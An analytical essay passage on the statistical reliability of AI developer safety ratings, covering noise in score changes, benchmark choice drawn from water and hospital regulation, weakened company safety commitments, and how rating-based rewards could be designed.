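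That argument holds for missed violations but not for false alarms. Missing a tenth of violations lowers both rates by a tenth, so the ratio stays the same. False alarms add roughly the same amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Suppose the reference truly violates the rules 0.5% of the time and a new system 1.5%. The true ratio is 3, which earns a grade of Poor. If the judges catch 98% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of safe answers, the measured rates are about 1.5% and 2.5%, and the ratio falls to 1.65, a grade of Fair. If they wrongly flag 2% of safe answers, it falls to 1.39, a grade of Good. Conversely, a system with a true rate of 0.2% should be graded Very Good, but 1% false alarms would reduce its grade to Good.

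The Excellent grade doesn't involve the reference, so false alarms count in full. If the judges wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of safe answers, even a system that never broke the rules would usually miss the top grade. Correcting both scores for the judges' error rates before dividing them would fix most of this, but would add noise.

### Why Britain's water regulator doesn't use the best company

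Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, has compared firms with their peers for much longer. Water companies are regional monopolies, so Ofwat sets limits on their revenue every five years. It uses statistical models to predict what each company should spend, given features such as its size and the population density of its area, and expects inefficient companies to catch up with a benchmark. Companies that reject its decisions can have the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reconsider them.

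In its price review for 2025 to 2030 (PR24), Ofwat set the benchmark for routine costs at the upper quartile, three quarters of the way up the ranking from least to most efficient company, rather than at the very top. The consultancy Oxera, in a report for Yorkshire Water on Ofwat's draft decision, noted that the CMA had used the same benchmark when it reconsidered the previous review, PR19. According to the CMA's *Base Costs Modelling Working Paper*, five of the 16 companies rejected Ofwat's PR24 decisions and disputed, among other things, the accuracy of the predicted costs and the upper-quartile benchmark.

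The CMA built new models that it considered simpler and more accurate, but kept the upper-quartile benchmark. It said in *Water PR24 References Final Determinations* (2026) that this protected customers from paying for inefficiency without endangering the supply of water. A benchmark that is too strict leaves a sound company short of money. According to the CMA's *Water PR24 References Final Determinations Volume 6* (2026), comparisons between companies can go wrong because there are few companies, they differ in ways that the regulator can't fully measure, and they know more about their own costs than it does. The company that looks cheapest may have an advantage that the model leaves out. To check how stable its results were, the CMA resampled the data 5,000 times and recalculated the efficiency scores each time.

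The choice of benchmark also depends on how precise the cost models are. For enhancement spending, which pays for improvements to the service, Ofwat used the median, an easier target than the upper quartile, according to its *Response to Common issues on expenditure allowances* (2025). When the CMA provisionally adopted more precise models for some of these projects, Ofwat objected that the CMA should also have set a stricter efficiency challenge. The same principle seems sound for safety ratings, where the benchmark can be closer to the best performer when the scores are more accurate.

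The upper quartile of the nine FLI scores is the third-highest, Google DeepMind's 2.01. If all nine developers were equally good, the top score would be too high by 0.30 on average and the third-highest by only 0.11, so using the quartile removes much of the winner's curse. But the quartile depends on which developers are in the group. Without Mistral, the newcomer in last place, it would be 2.08, so adding a weak developer made the target easier for everyone even though nobody's practices had changed. Water regulators have less of this problem because the companies they compare rarely change.

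The case for leaning towards leniency is also less clear for an AI regulator than for Ofwat, because a safety benchmark that is too easy puts the public at risk rather than making customers overpay.

### When the reference point moves

Laws and standards often refer to the "state of the art" instead of listing exact requirements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does this in its safety provisions. This wording lets a rule become stricter as methods improve, without anyone having to rewrite it. MLCommons likewise expects the reference for AILuminate to improve as accessible systems get safer.

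A reference point based on what companies do can fall. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. A regulator that took the leading companies' commitments as the state of the art would now have to accept weaker pledges than before. The standard would not fall if the state of the art meant the best methods known to researchers, because researchers would still know those methods after companies stopped promising to use them. But the regulator would then have to decide which methods are ready for use, and companies would probably dispute its choices.

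Companies' own rules can have the same flaw. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards. Suppose each company allows itself to release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. After five such releases, the highest risk on the market could be 61% higher, even though every company followed its rule.

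Noise makes the rule even looser. If four rival models are equally risky and each risk estimate has an independent standard error of 10%, the highest of the four estimates will be about 10% too high on average. This is the winner's curse again, applied to the model that looks most dangerous. A company that compares itself with the highest estimate gets roughly twice the intended allowance.

An absolute limit on acceptable risk would avoid this, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it would also make any weakening visible. All twelve companies they assessed score below 25% for defining one. California's SB-53 instead uses a large developer's own published framework as the reference point, allowing fines of up to $1 million for violating it. That reference point doesn't depend on competitors, but the company may be able to lower it by publishing a weaker framework.

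Another option is to let the benchmark rise but never fall. The simplest version keeps the highest score that any developer has ever received, but noise would tend to inflate that score. If Anthropic's true level stayed at 2.66 for five editions with the same assumed noise, the highest of its five scores would average 2.89. Keeping the practices themselves would work better. If a company dropped a specific commitment, raters could keep it in the benchmark until the company explained why it no longer made sense. Some changes will be legitimate, but Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily tell which, because companies often revise their frameworks without recording or justifying the changes.

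## Telling real improvement from noise

The change in a developer's score between two editions of a rating contains the noise of both scores. If the two errors are independent and each FLI score has the assumed standard error of 0.20, the standard error of the change, $\text{SE}_{\text{change}}$, is 0.28, the same as for the difference between two companies' scores. A change must then exceed about 0.55 points (1.96 standard errors) to be distinguishable from zero. Eight companies appear in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions.

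| Developer | Change in score | Change in standard errors | Letter grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | +0.22 | +0.8 | D, then D+ |
| Anthropic | -0.01 | 0.0 | C+ both times |
| OpenAI | -0.03 | -0.1 | C+, then C |
| Google DeepMind | -0.07 | -0.2 | C both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | -0.11 | -0.4 | D- both times |
| Z.ai | -0.24 | -0.8 | D, then D- |
| xAI | -0.52 | -1.8 | D, then F |
| DeepSeek | -0.55 | -1.9 | D, then F |

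None of the changes passes the threshold, though DeepSeek's decrease misses it by less than 0.01. Even if DeepSeek's decrease had just passed, it would be weak evidence of a real change, because with eight companies and no real changes, at least one would pass by chance about a third of the time. Correcting for eight tests raises the threshold to 0.77.

The Future of Life Institute nevertheless lists "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates" among its key findings, citing Meta's rise from sixth to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek lost more points than xAI but isn't mentioned there, probably because it fell only from seventh to eighth. In the winter edition, the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of one another. If five companies were equally good, each would move an average of 1.6 places between two editions by chance.

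### How reliable the changes are

The eight changes have a variance of 0.069. Noise alone would be expected to produce a variance of $0.20^2 + 0.20^2 = 0.08$, so on these assumptions the data contain no sign that any company moved relative to the others. The reliability of the changes is

$$1 - \frac{\text{SE}_{\text{change}}^2}{\text{Var}(\text{change})}$$

which comes out slightly below zero, and in practice means zero. Yet the scores themselves have a reliability of 0.91 in winter and 0.94 in summer. Scores can be reliable while changes are not because most of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences, such as Anthropic's lead over Alibaba Cloud. Subtracting one edition from the other removes those differences and leaves the noise.

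Eight score changes are too few to rule out real changes in performance. The 95% interval for their variance runs from 0.03 to 0.29, so real changes could have had a typical size of nearly half a point. The noise may also be smaller than the calculation assumes, because six of the seven summer reviewers had also graded the winter edition. If a reviewer overrates xAI by the same amount both times, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two scores have equal standard errors and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the change is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be if the errors were independent.

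The winter panel had eight members, so $\rho$ would be about 0.8 if the returning reviewers' errors about each company stayed exactly the same, and proportionately lower if only part of each error persisted. (This treats every reviewer as grading every domain, which they didn't.)

| Share of a reviewer's error variance that persists | Standard error of a change | Threshold | Reliability of the changes | Changes that pass |
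|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0 | None |
| Half | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.30 | xAI, DeepSeek |
| Four fifths | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.58 | xAI, DeepSeek |
| All | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.77 | xAI, DeepSeek |

Meta's gain fails the test in every row. The declines of xAI and DeepSeek pass if reviewers' opinions are at least moderately stable, which seems likely. With the correction for eight tests, however, they would also fail in the second row.

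The winter scores also hint that a standard error of 0.20 is too high. The standard deviation of the five lower companies' scores was 0.08 in winter and grew to 0.32 by summer. If the five had been equally good in winter, a standard error of 0.20 would have produced a spread as small as 0.08 only about 4% of the time. This evidence is weaker than the 4% suggests, since the five stand out as a group partly because their scores were so close. If the standard error were 0.10, xAI and DeepSeek would pass even with independent panels, but Meta would need a standard error below 0.08.

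Keeping the same reviewers reduces the number needed to measure change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of 0.3 points, about one grade step, a publisher would need about 49 reviewers per edition if it used a new panel each time, but about ten if it kept the same panel and four fifths of the error variance persisted. However, reviewers who remember their earlier grades may be slow to revise them, which would hide real change. FLI could check how much opinions persist by computing the change in each returning reviewer's grade for each company, then publishing the average and standard error without the individual grades.

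### Changes created by a cut-off

Letter grades make small changes look larger. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score moved from 2.31 to 2.28, across the boundary at 2.3.

Noise can change a company's letter about as often when its true level is in the middle of a grade's range as when it is on a boundary. Suppose a company's true level stays at 2.15, in the middle of the range for a C. With a standard error of 0.20, it gets a C only 55% of the time, and its letters in two independent editions differ about 60% of the time. For a company exactly on the boundary at 2.3, the letters differ 58% of the time. Similar calculations for the eight companies in the FLI index give an average of about 60%, so noise alone would change about five of the eight letters, which is how many actually changed.

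No company failed in winter, and three did in summer, including the newcomer Mistral. One of the three, xAI, scored 0.65, only 0.05 below the lowest D-. If its true level is 0.65, a new panel would give it a passing grade 40% of the time. A publisher that wants to print arrows to show changes in score should base them on each change and its standard error, and omit the arrow when the change is too small to distinguish from zero.

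### Regression to the mean

The lowest scorers in one edition tend to score higher in the next even if nothing has changed. If five companies all have a true level of 1.0 and each score has a standard error of 0.20, the lowest score averages 0.77. The company with that score was unlucky, but its luck in the next edition will be average, so its next score averages 1.0. It appears to have improved by 0.23 on average, and the top company appears to have declined by the same amount.

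Suppose the publisher had sent the lowest scorer a list of recommendations after the first edition. The recommendations would seem to have worked. To find out whether they did, the publisher would need to compare the company with others that scored equally badly but received no recommendations. Similarly, paying companies for improvement would reward some of them for earlier bad luck.

Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for Meta's gain of 0.22, even though the gain is almost the same size as the one in this example. Meta's winter score of 1.10 was already slightly above the average of the lower five companies, 1.08. xAI had the highest score of the five, so some decline was likely, but the expected fall was only 0.09 if the five were really equal. Regression to the mean would also have brought the lower five and the top three slightly closer together, but the lower five fell by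 an average of 0.24 while the top three hardly moved.

Among the six companies scored in all three editions of Stanford's transparency index, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025, according to Wan and colleagues. Regression to the mean can't explain this reversal, because a high score that was partly due to luck would tend to fall back towards the average, not far below it. Either the companies or the questions must have changed, and both did.

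### When the rating itself changes

FLI's summer edition added two indicators to the current harms domain, bringing it to nine. One covers companies' records on serious safety incidents, and the other covers their military work. If reviewers weighted all nine equally, getting an F instead of a C on both new indicators would lower a company's overall score by only 0.07. xAI got an F in this domain in both editions, so the domain can account for at most 0.12 of the drop in xAI's overall score.

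The survey is a more likely explanation. xAI answered it only for the winter edition, and Meta answered it only for the summer one.

| Domain | xAI, winter | xAI, summer | Meta, winter | Meta, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- | D | D+ |
| Current harms | F | F | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | D | F | D | D+ |
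| Information sharing | C | D | D- | D+ |

The survey matters most for governance and information sharing. Based on the range of scores each letter grade could represent, these two domains account for between 0.17 and 0.43 of xAI's 0.52-point fall. Some of that may be a real decline in openness, since refusing to answer is a way of sharing less. The drop in these domains is much weaker evidence that xAI's safety practices got worse. DeepSeek did not answer the survey in either edition, so a change in participation cannot explain its fall.

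Meta's current harms grade fell, unlike its grades in most other domains. Reviewers mentioned its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. The new incident indicator covers this kind of evidence, so the added indicators may have hidden part of an improvement elsewhere.

The panel's strictness can also change between editions. Two members left after winter and one joined. If the two who left had each graded half a point higher than the six who stayed, they would have raised the winter scores by 0.125, which is most of the average fall of 0.16 across the eight companies. Reviewers' expectations may have risen too. For the summer edition, FLI added California, New York and Illinois laws to the background material on companies' obligations, and a practice that once looked generous may seem ordinary when a law requires it.

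The transparency index's average score changed much more, rising from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then falling to about 41 in 2025. The questions were the same in the first two editions, but in 2024 companies wrote their own reports and could add information they had never published. They did so on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of these additions disclosed new facts, such as the computing power used to train a model. Others only clarified that an issue did not apply, for example that the company used no human labour to create training data.

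The 2025 fall, which Wan and colleagues describe as a reversal of the earlier progress, coincided with changes to both the indicators and the group of companies. The team replaced most of the indicators and, as Stanford CRFM explains, deliberately made several of them harder. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney entered the index with scores of 32 or less. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49, so they account for about half of the 17-point fall. Among companies scored in both years, the changes range from a loss of 37 points for Mistral to substantial gains for IBM and Writer. Harder indicators alone can't easily explain such a wide range, but they could have affected some companies much more than others.

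SaferAI's ratings have a similar break, because only the first edition, in 2024, counted documents other than safety frameworks. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), a summary by a regulatory news service, reports that SaferAI's score for Meta rose from 14% to 22% in a year. Those two scores probably come from before and after the change in scope. If the criteria and weights stayed the same, ignoring other documents could only have lowered Meta's later score, so its real gain might be larger than eight percentage points. If either changed too, the two scores aren't on the same scale.

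### How to link two editions

The simplest remedy is to compare editions on the indicators they share, which educational testers call common items or anchors. Suppose an index has 100 yes-or-no indicators and replaces half of them. A company scores 60 in the old edition and 45 in the new one. On the 50 shared indicators, it scored 30 before and 28 now.

| Indicators | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
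| Common | 30 of 50 (60%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Replaced or new | 30 of 50 (60%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Total | 60 | 45 |

The company's like-for-like score has fallen by four percentage points, so most of the 15-point drop comes from the harder new indicators. A like-for-like comparison needs enough common indicators, and they must represent the index as a whole. The transparency index kept only nine indicators unchanged, so a single disclosure would move the like-for-like score by about 11 percentage points.

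FLI has a much better basis for linking its two editions, because five of its six domains kept the same number of indicators under the same titles. Without any new grading, it could publish the average of those five domains for both editions, using only the six returning reviewers.

When too few items are the same, the publisher can score the old evidence again under the new rubric. The total change then splits into two parts:

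$$\underbrace{S_{\text{new evidence}}^{\text{new rubric}} - S_{\text{old evidence}}^{\text{new rubric}}}_{\text{change in the company}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{old evidence}}^{\text{new rubric}} - S_{\text{old evidence}}^{\text{old rubric}}}_{\text{change in the rubric}}$$

If a company's old evidence scored 60 under the old rubric and scores 48 under the new one, the change in rubric accounts for a 12-point drop. If its new evidence then scores 44 under the new rubric, the company itself has declined by 4 points. The same graders should score both sets of evidence under the new rubric, in random order, so that a change in strictness isn't mistaken for a change in the company.

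Old evidence may not cover new indicators, however. The companies' 2024 transparency reports addressed the old indicators, so a company might have been willing to disclose its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) but had no reason to include it. Rescoring would then make the company look less transparent in 2024 than it would have been if asked, and could create a false improvement. Frameworks are easier to rescore because the old text still exists in full. Stelling and colleagues did something similar when companies revised their frameworks during the study. They rescored the affected criteria, then checked the other companies' marks for consistency.

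A publisher can also grade one edition with both the old and new methods and print both sets of scores. Readers would compare the old-method scores with earlier editions and the new-method scores with later ones. SaferAI, for example, could have published two sets of 2025 ratings, one based on all documents and one on frameworks alone. Using both methods almost doubles the grading work for that edition, but the publisher doesn't have to guess how an old company report would have scored on a new question.

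### Catching up with a moving frontier

A developer's gap to best practice can shrink because the developer improves or because the frontier falls. The Malmquist index, named after the Swedish economist Sten Malmquist, separates the two. Suppose the frontier is $F_1$ in the first edition and $F_2$ in the second. With one measure of performance and no change in resources, the decomposition is

$$\frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1} = \underbrace{\frac{\theta_2/F_2}{\theta_1/F_1}}_{\text{catching up}} \times \underbrace{\frac{F_2}{F_1}}_{\text{frontier movement}}$$

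The first factor compares how much of the frontier the developer reached in each edition. Here are three hypothetical developers, on a scale with a meaningful zero such as SaferAI's:

| Developer's level | Frontier | Total change | Catching up | Frontier movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, then 24% | 40%, then 60% | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| 20%, then 24% | 40%, then 40% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 20%, then 20% | 40%, then 32% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

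The first developer improved by a fifth but fell further behind. The third did not change but still appears to catch up, because best practice got worse. With several dimensions, the frontier may move further for some combinations of strengths than for others. The full index therefore measures the frontier's movement at the developer's old and new combinations and takes the geometric mean.

FLI's scale has no meaningful zero, so differences between scores are more reliable than ratios. Meta's gap to Anthropic shrank by 0.23, from 1.57 to 1.34, because Meta's score rose by 0.22 and Anthropic's fell by 0.01. But the change in the gap depends on four noisy scores. If their errors are independent, the change has a standard error of 0.40 and would have to exceed 0.78 to be distinguishable from zero.

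The nearly constant top score also hides changes in individual domains. The best grade rose in current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance, but fell from a B to a C+ in risk assessment and from an A- to a B+ in information sharing. If these changes are real, the leading companies improved some practices and got worse at others. But domain grades are noisier than overall scores, and picking the best grade in each domain tends to select one that noise has inflated (the winner's curse). This bias doesn't necessarily cancel between editions, because it is smaller when one company is further ahead of the rest.

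### Whether ratings notice weaker commitments

Some declines are easy to verify because companies have changed the wording of published promises, and these cases roughly test whether ratings can detect them. In February 2026, between FLI's two editions, Anthropic released version 3 of its safety framework, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. One FLI reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-.

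Both judgments could be sound. Reviewers credited the framework's detailed thresholds, accountability arrangements and external reviews, which may have outweighed the dropped promise. The rise may also have been tiny, since a hundredth of a point can change a letter grade. But readers couldn't have learned from the grade that Anthropic had dropped one of its best-known commitments. The Future of Life Institute reported the reversal in its text, where it also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges. Google DeepMind was the only one of the four companies whose frameworks grade fell.

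Whether a revision counts as a decline can also depend on the starting point. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August. The Future of Life Institute listed the published framework as progress in its winter edition. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and found the final one weaker in several places. It replaced a commitment to outside testing of xAI's safeguards with a statement that xAI might give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. It changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that xAI "may" do so. It also dropped specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber evaluations.

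Google DeepMind's revision was similar. An earlier version of its framework gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the later version referred only to substantial acceleration over historical rates. It also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed the company to consider whether a model adds much risk beyond what competitors' models already pose.

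These changes lowered xAI's marks on five of SaferAI's 65 criteria and Google DeepMind's on four, but their total scores would barely change. If each affected mark fell from 50% to 25% and all criteria counted equally, xAI would lose 1.9 points overall and Google DeepMind 1.5. Two or three modest improvements on other criteria could cancel either loss.

Comparing the old and new text of a promise is much more precise than comparing two overall scores, because the same reader can see both versions. The transparency index can also reveal declines this way. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The company's total score for 2025 was still among the top three in the index.

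A company may weaken a commitment without weakening its practice. It may have learned that its original threshold was badly chosen, or shortened the public document while keeping the internal procedure. Anthropic published extensive reasons for its revision, so outsiders can judge them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies publish a log of such changes with the reason for each. Until companies do so, raters could list dropped and weakened commitments beside the scores, so that improvements in other areas can't offset them.

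## Designing rewards for safety level and improvement

A developer can gain from a good safety rating in several ways. Customers, recruits and the press may think better of it. Governments could favor it when buying AI systems, or could inspect it less often. Insurers could charge it lower premiums, and a regulator could pay it. Of these benefits, only reputation clearly depends on published ratings today. The European Commission offers a lighter administrative burden to companies that sign its code of practice, regardless of their ratings. California's SB-53 allows fines for developers that break their own frameworks, also regardless of rating. Governments and insurers do not appear to use the ratings to choose suppliers or set premiums.

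Markets also reward some kinds of safety without any rating. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Accidents cost the agencies money, so safer AI is worth more to them. But the supplier may invest too little in safety, because its fees capture only part of the benefit. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, for which market rewards are probably weaker because most of the victims would not be customers.

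### Prizes for first place

The simplest reward goes to whoever comes first. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out how strongly such a contest motivates people. Two contestants each choose a level of performance $\mu$, which costs them $C(\mu)$, and luck then adds noise to the result. The winner gets $W_1$ and the loser $W_2$. If contestant $j$ performs slightly better, its chance of winning rises by the density $g$ of the difference between the two noise terms. It therefore keeps improving until

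$$(W_1 - W_2)\,g(\mu_j - \mu_k) = C'(\mu_j)$$

The left side is the marginal gain from effort and the right side is its marginal cost. Between equal contestants the density is $g(0)$. If each score has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$g(0) = \frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}$$

so doubling the noise halves the incentive. Suppose first place is worth $10 million more than second, and each score has the standard error of 0.20 assumed for the FLI index. A developer that raises its level by 0.1 points raises its chance of winning by about 14 percentage points, which is worth $1.4 million. With a standard error of 0.40, the same improvement is worth $0.7 million.

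The organiser can restore the incentive by doubling the prize gap. Lazear and Rosen show that, if contestants are indifferent to risk, the right prize gap produces the efficient amount of effort however noisy the contest is. Doubling the gap also makes more money depend on luck.

These results assume equal contestants, but AI developers are far from equal. If the summer 2026 FLI scores were the true safety levels, a 0.1-point improvement by Meta would barely change its chance of beating Anthropic, and would raise its expected winnings from a $10 million prize by less than $100. With twice the noise, the same improvement would add about $50,000, because Meta would be more likely to win by luck. A prize for first place therefore gives the weakest developers almost no reason to improve, and more accurate scores reduce their incentive further.

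The practical advantage of tournaments is that an employer may find it cheaper to identify the best performer than to measure everyone's output. A safety rating has to score developers before it can rank them, so it doesn't get this saving and could base rewards on the scores directly.

### Paying in proportion to the score

A linear contract pays a fixed sum plus an amount $b$ for each point of the score. Suppose a developer's effort raises its true level by $e$ at a cost of $ce^2/2$, the score has noise variance $v$, and the developer's aversion to risk is $r$. After subtracting the cost of effort and of bearing risk, the contract is worth

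$$a + be - \frac{ce^2}{2} - \frac{r b^2 v}{2}$$

to the developer, where $a$ is the fixed sum. The developer does best by choosing $e = b/c$. If a point of safety is worth 1 to the public, the slope that maximises the combined benefit is

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + rcv}$$

A larger $b$ produces more effort but makes the developer's income depend more on noise.

Suppose a point is worth $100 million to the public, and use that as the unit of money. Set $c$ at 2, so that gaining half a point costs $25 million. Set $r$ at 5, so that the company is cautious enough to pay $2.5 million to avoid a coin toss that would win or lose it $10 million. With a standard error of 0.20, $v$ is 0.04 and the best slope is $1/1.4 = 0.71$, or $71 million per point. The developer then improves by 0.36 points. With a standard error of 0.40, the slope would fall to $38 million per point and the improvement to 0.19 points.

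A large developer with diversified shareholders should care much less about such a gamble. If it would pay only $25,000 to avoid the same coin toss, the best slope is 0.996, and noise hardly matters. The formula fits better if a company ties its executives' bonuses to a safety rating, since people dislike risking their own income, or if the developer is small and one bad year could ruin it. For the largest developers, risk aversion is a poor reason to keep rewards small. A better reason is that scores leave out much of what matters for safety, so strong rewards could draw effort towards whatever the rating measures.

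### Judging developers by their peers

A regulator often doesn't know how much safety it can reasonably expect. In 1985, the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed yardstick competition as a solution for regulated monopolies. The regulator bases each firm's price on the average costs of other similar firms. A firm that cuts its costs keeps the savings, because its own costs don't affect its price. The regulator never has to work out what the costs should be. If the firms are identical, each one cuts costs by the efficient amount.

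A safety version would pay each developer according to its lead over the average score of its peers. Leaving out the developer's own score matters here too, because if the average covered all nine developers in the FLI index, each one would raise its own target by a ninth of any improvement it made.

Bengt Holmström, another economist, worked out when comparisons of this kind help. A peer's score should affect a developer's reward only if it reveals something about the luck in that developer's own score. Suppose each score contains a shared shock with variance $\sigma_c^2$, such as a panel that is unusually strict this year, and separate noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$. A developer's own score has noise variance $\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2$. Subtracting the average of $m$ peers removes the shared shock but adds the peers' separate noise, which leaves

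$$\sigma_e^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

The comparison therefore reduces noise only if $\sigma_c^2 > \sigma_e^2/m$. If the separate noise has a standard deviation of 0.20, the shared shock's standard deviation must exceed about 0.07 with eight peers, or 0.20 with one peer.

If the panel's strictness varied between editions by 0.15 points, comparison with eight peers would cut the noise in each developer's reward from 0.25 to 0.21. If strictness did not vary, the same comparison would increase the noise slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21, and comparison with a single rival would increase it to 0.28. Comparison is therefore fairly low-risk for the whole FLI table, but riskier if a regulator decides that only two or three developers are similar enough to compare.

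Subtracting the average also removes real changes that the whole industry shares. If every developer weakened its safety commitments by the same amount, their rewards would stay the same. Payments based on each developer's lead over its peers add up to zero, so if all of them cut their safety work equally, each would save money without losing any reward. Lazear and Rosen's model assumes that contestants don't communicate or collude, but a handful of AI companies that watch one another closely might all cut their safety work without any agreement.

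Relative rewards also give developers a reason to lower a rival's score. In a contest between two developers, lowering the other's score by 0.1 earns the same reward as raising one's own by 0.1. If the target is the average of eight peers, lowering one peer's score earns only an eighth as much. Some ways of lowering a rival's score benefit the public, such as finding and reporting a flaw in its model. More worryingly, developers also have a reason to keep safety research secret, because a method that would make every developer safer earns its inventor a larger reward if nobody else has it.

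### Five reward rules compared

An example with five invented developers shows how much the choice of reward rule matters. Only Maple's true safety level has changed since last year. All ten scores contain noise, and the largest error is 0.3 points, or 1.5 standard errors.

| Developer | True level last year | True level this year | Score last year | Score this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
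| Hazel | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Larch | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.05 |
| Maple | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Oak | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The rules pay as follows:

- **Rank prize:** $10 million for the highest score.
- **Fixed standard:** $5 million for any score of at least 2.0.
- **Distance from the frontier:** $6 million, less $4 million per point of gap to the top score.
- **Improvement:** $10 million per point gained since last year, with no penalty for a fall.
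- **Higher of the two:** either $4 million per point above 1.0 or the improvement payment, whichever is larger.

The next table gives the payments in millions of dollars. The figures in brackets are what each developer would receive if the scores had no noise.

| Developer | Rank prize | Fixed standard | Distance from frontier | Improvement | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 0 (10) | 5 (5) | 5.2 (6.0) | 0 (0) | 5.2 (5.6) |
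| Hazel | 10 (0) | 5 (5) | 6.0 (5.2) | 4.0 (0) | 6.0 (4.8) |
| Larch | 0 (0) | 5 (0) | 4.2 (4.0) | 2.5 (0) | 4.2 (3.6) |
| Maple | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1.6 (2.4) | 2.0 (5.0) | 2.0 (5.0) |
| Oak | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.8 (0.8) | 4.0 (0) | 4.0 (0.4) |

Hazel wins the rank prize by luck, and Fir, the best developer, gets nothing. With this much noise, Fir would lose the prize about one year in four.

Larch passes the fixed standard by luck, since its true level is 0.1 points too low and it would pass 31% of the time. The standard also gives developers uneven incentives. A small improvement is worth about $8.8 million per point to Larch, which is close to the standard, but only $0.4 million per point to Maple and almost nothing to Oak.

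Noise does the least damage when the reward depends on distance from the frontier. No developer's payment is wrong by more than $0.8 million, because a small error in a score causes only a small error in the payment. But Fir and Maple each lose $0.4 million because noise raised the score of Hazel, which sets the frontier. This reward also gives a developer that is clearly in front no reason to improve, since its gap is already zero. The regulator could fix this by measuring each developer against its best rival and paying extra for a lead.

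The improvement rule is the least accurate. It pays Oak twice as much as Maple, although Maple is the only developer that improved. Oak's gain is only regression to the mean after an unlucky score last year. Because the rule ignores drops in score, noise alone would earn a developer whose safety hadn't changed an average of $1.1 million a year. Charging developers for drops at the same rate would bring that average to zero.

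The higher-of-two rule rewards Fir for being good and gives Maple a reason to improve while it is still far behind. However, it pays each developer for whichever of two noisy measures came out better, so it tends to pay for good luck. Over many repetitions, Oak would average about $1.3 million a year, compared with $0.6 million if only its level counted.

### How Medicare rewards hospitals

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, has used a higher-of-two rule since October 2012. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the scheme, withholds part of the payments to about 3,100 hospitals and redistributes the money according to their performance (CMS, *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program*). The regulations set the withheld share at 2% (eCFR, *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*).

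For most measures, CMS sets two standards from an earlier baseline period. The threshold is the median hospital's performance and the benchmark is the average of the top tenth of hospitals. A hospital that reaches the benchmark gets 10 points. Below that, it gets the higher of two scores, each rounded to a whole number:

$$\text{achievement} = 9 \times \frac{\text{performance} - \text{threshold}}{\text{benchmark} - \text{threshold}} + 0.5$$

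$$\text{improvement} = 10 \times \frac{\text{performance} - \text{own baseline}}{\text{benchmark} - \text{own baseline}} - 0.5$$

Achievement points run from 1 to 9 for hospitals that reach the threshold, and improvement points from 0 to 9.

For example, Shelby Baptist Medical Center in Alabama went from 1.052 to 1.017 on a measure of Medicare spending per patient, according to the 2026 results from CMS. Lower is better on this measure, and the threshold and the benchmark both come from the current period. The hospital earned nothing for achievement because its score was above the threshold of 0.986. But it had covered 15% of the distance from its own baseline to the benchmark of 0.826, so the improvement formula gives $1.54 - 0.5$, which rounds to 1 point.

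CMS then combines the measures into four equally weighted domains and pays hospitals in proportion to their total scores. It chooses the slope so that the payments add up to the money withheld. Hospitals know most of the standards in advance, but they still compete because total payments are fixed, so one hospital's higher score slightly reduces what the others receive.

Averaging the top tenth reduces the winner's curse, but it doesn't work well for rare events. The benchmark for every hospital infection in the scheme is zero cases. A hospital qualifies for an infection measure if its expected number of infections, given its patients, is at least one. If infections occur independently, a hospital whose true average matches an expected number of one has a 37% chance of having no infections and getting full marks. An equally careful hospital with an expected number of ten has a 0.005% chance.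 AI benchmarks on which several models have no failures would create the same problem if some developers' models were tested on fewer prompts than others.

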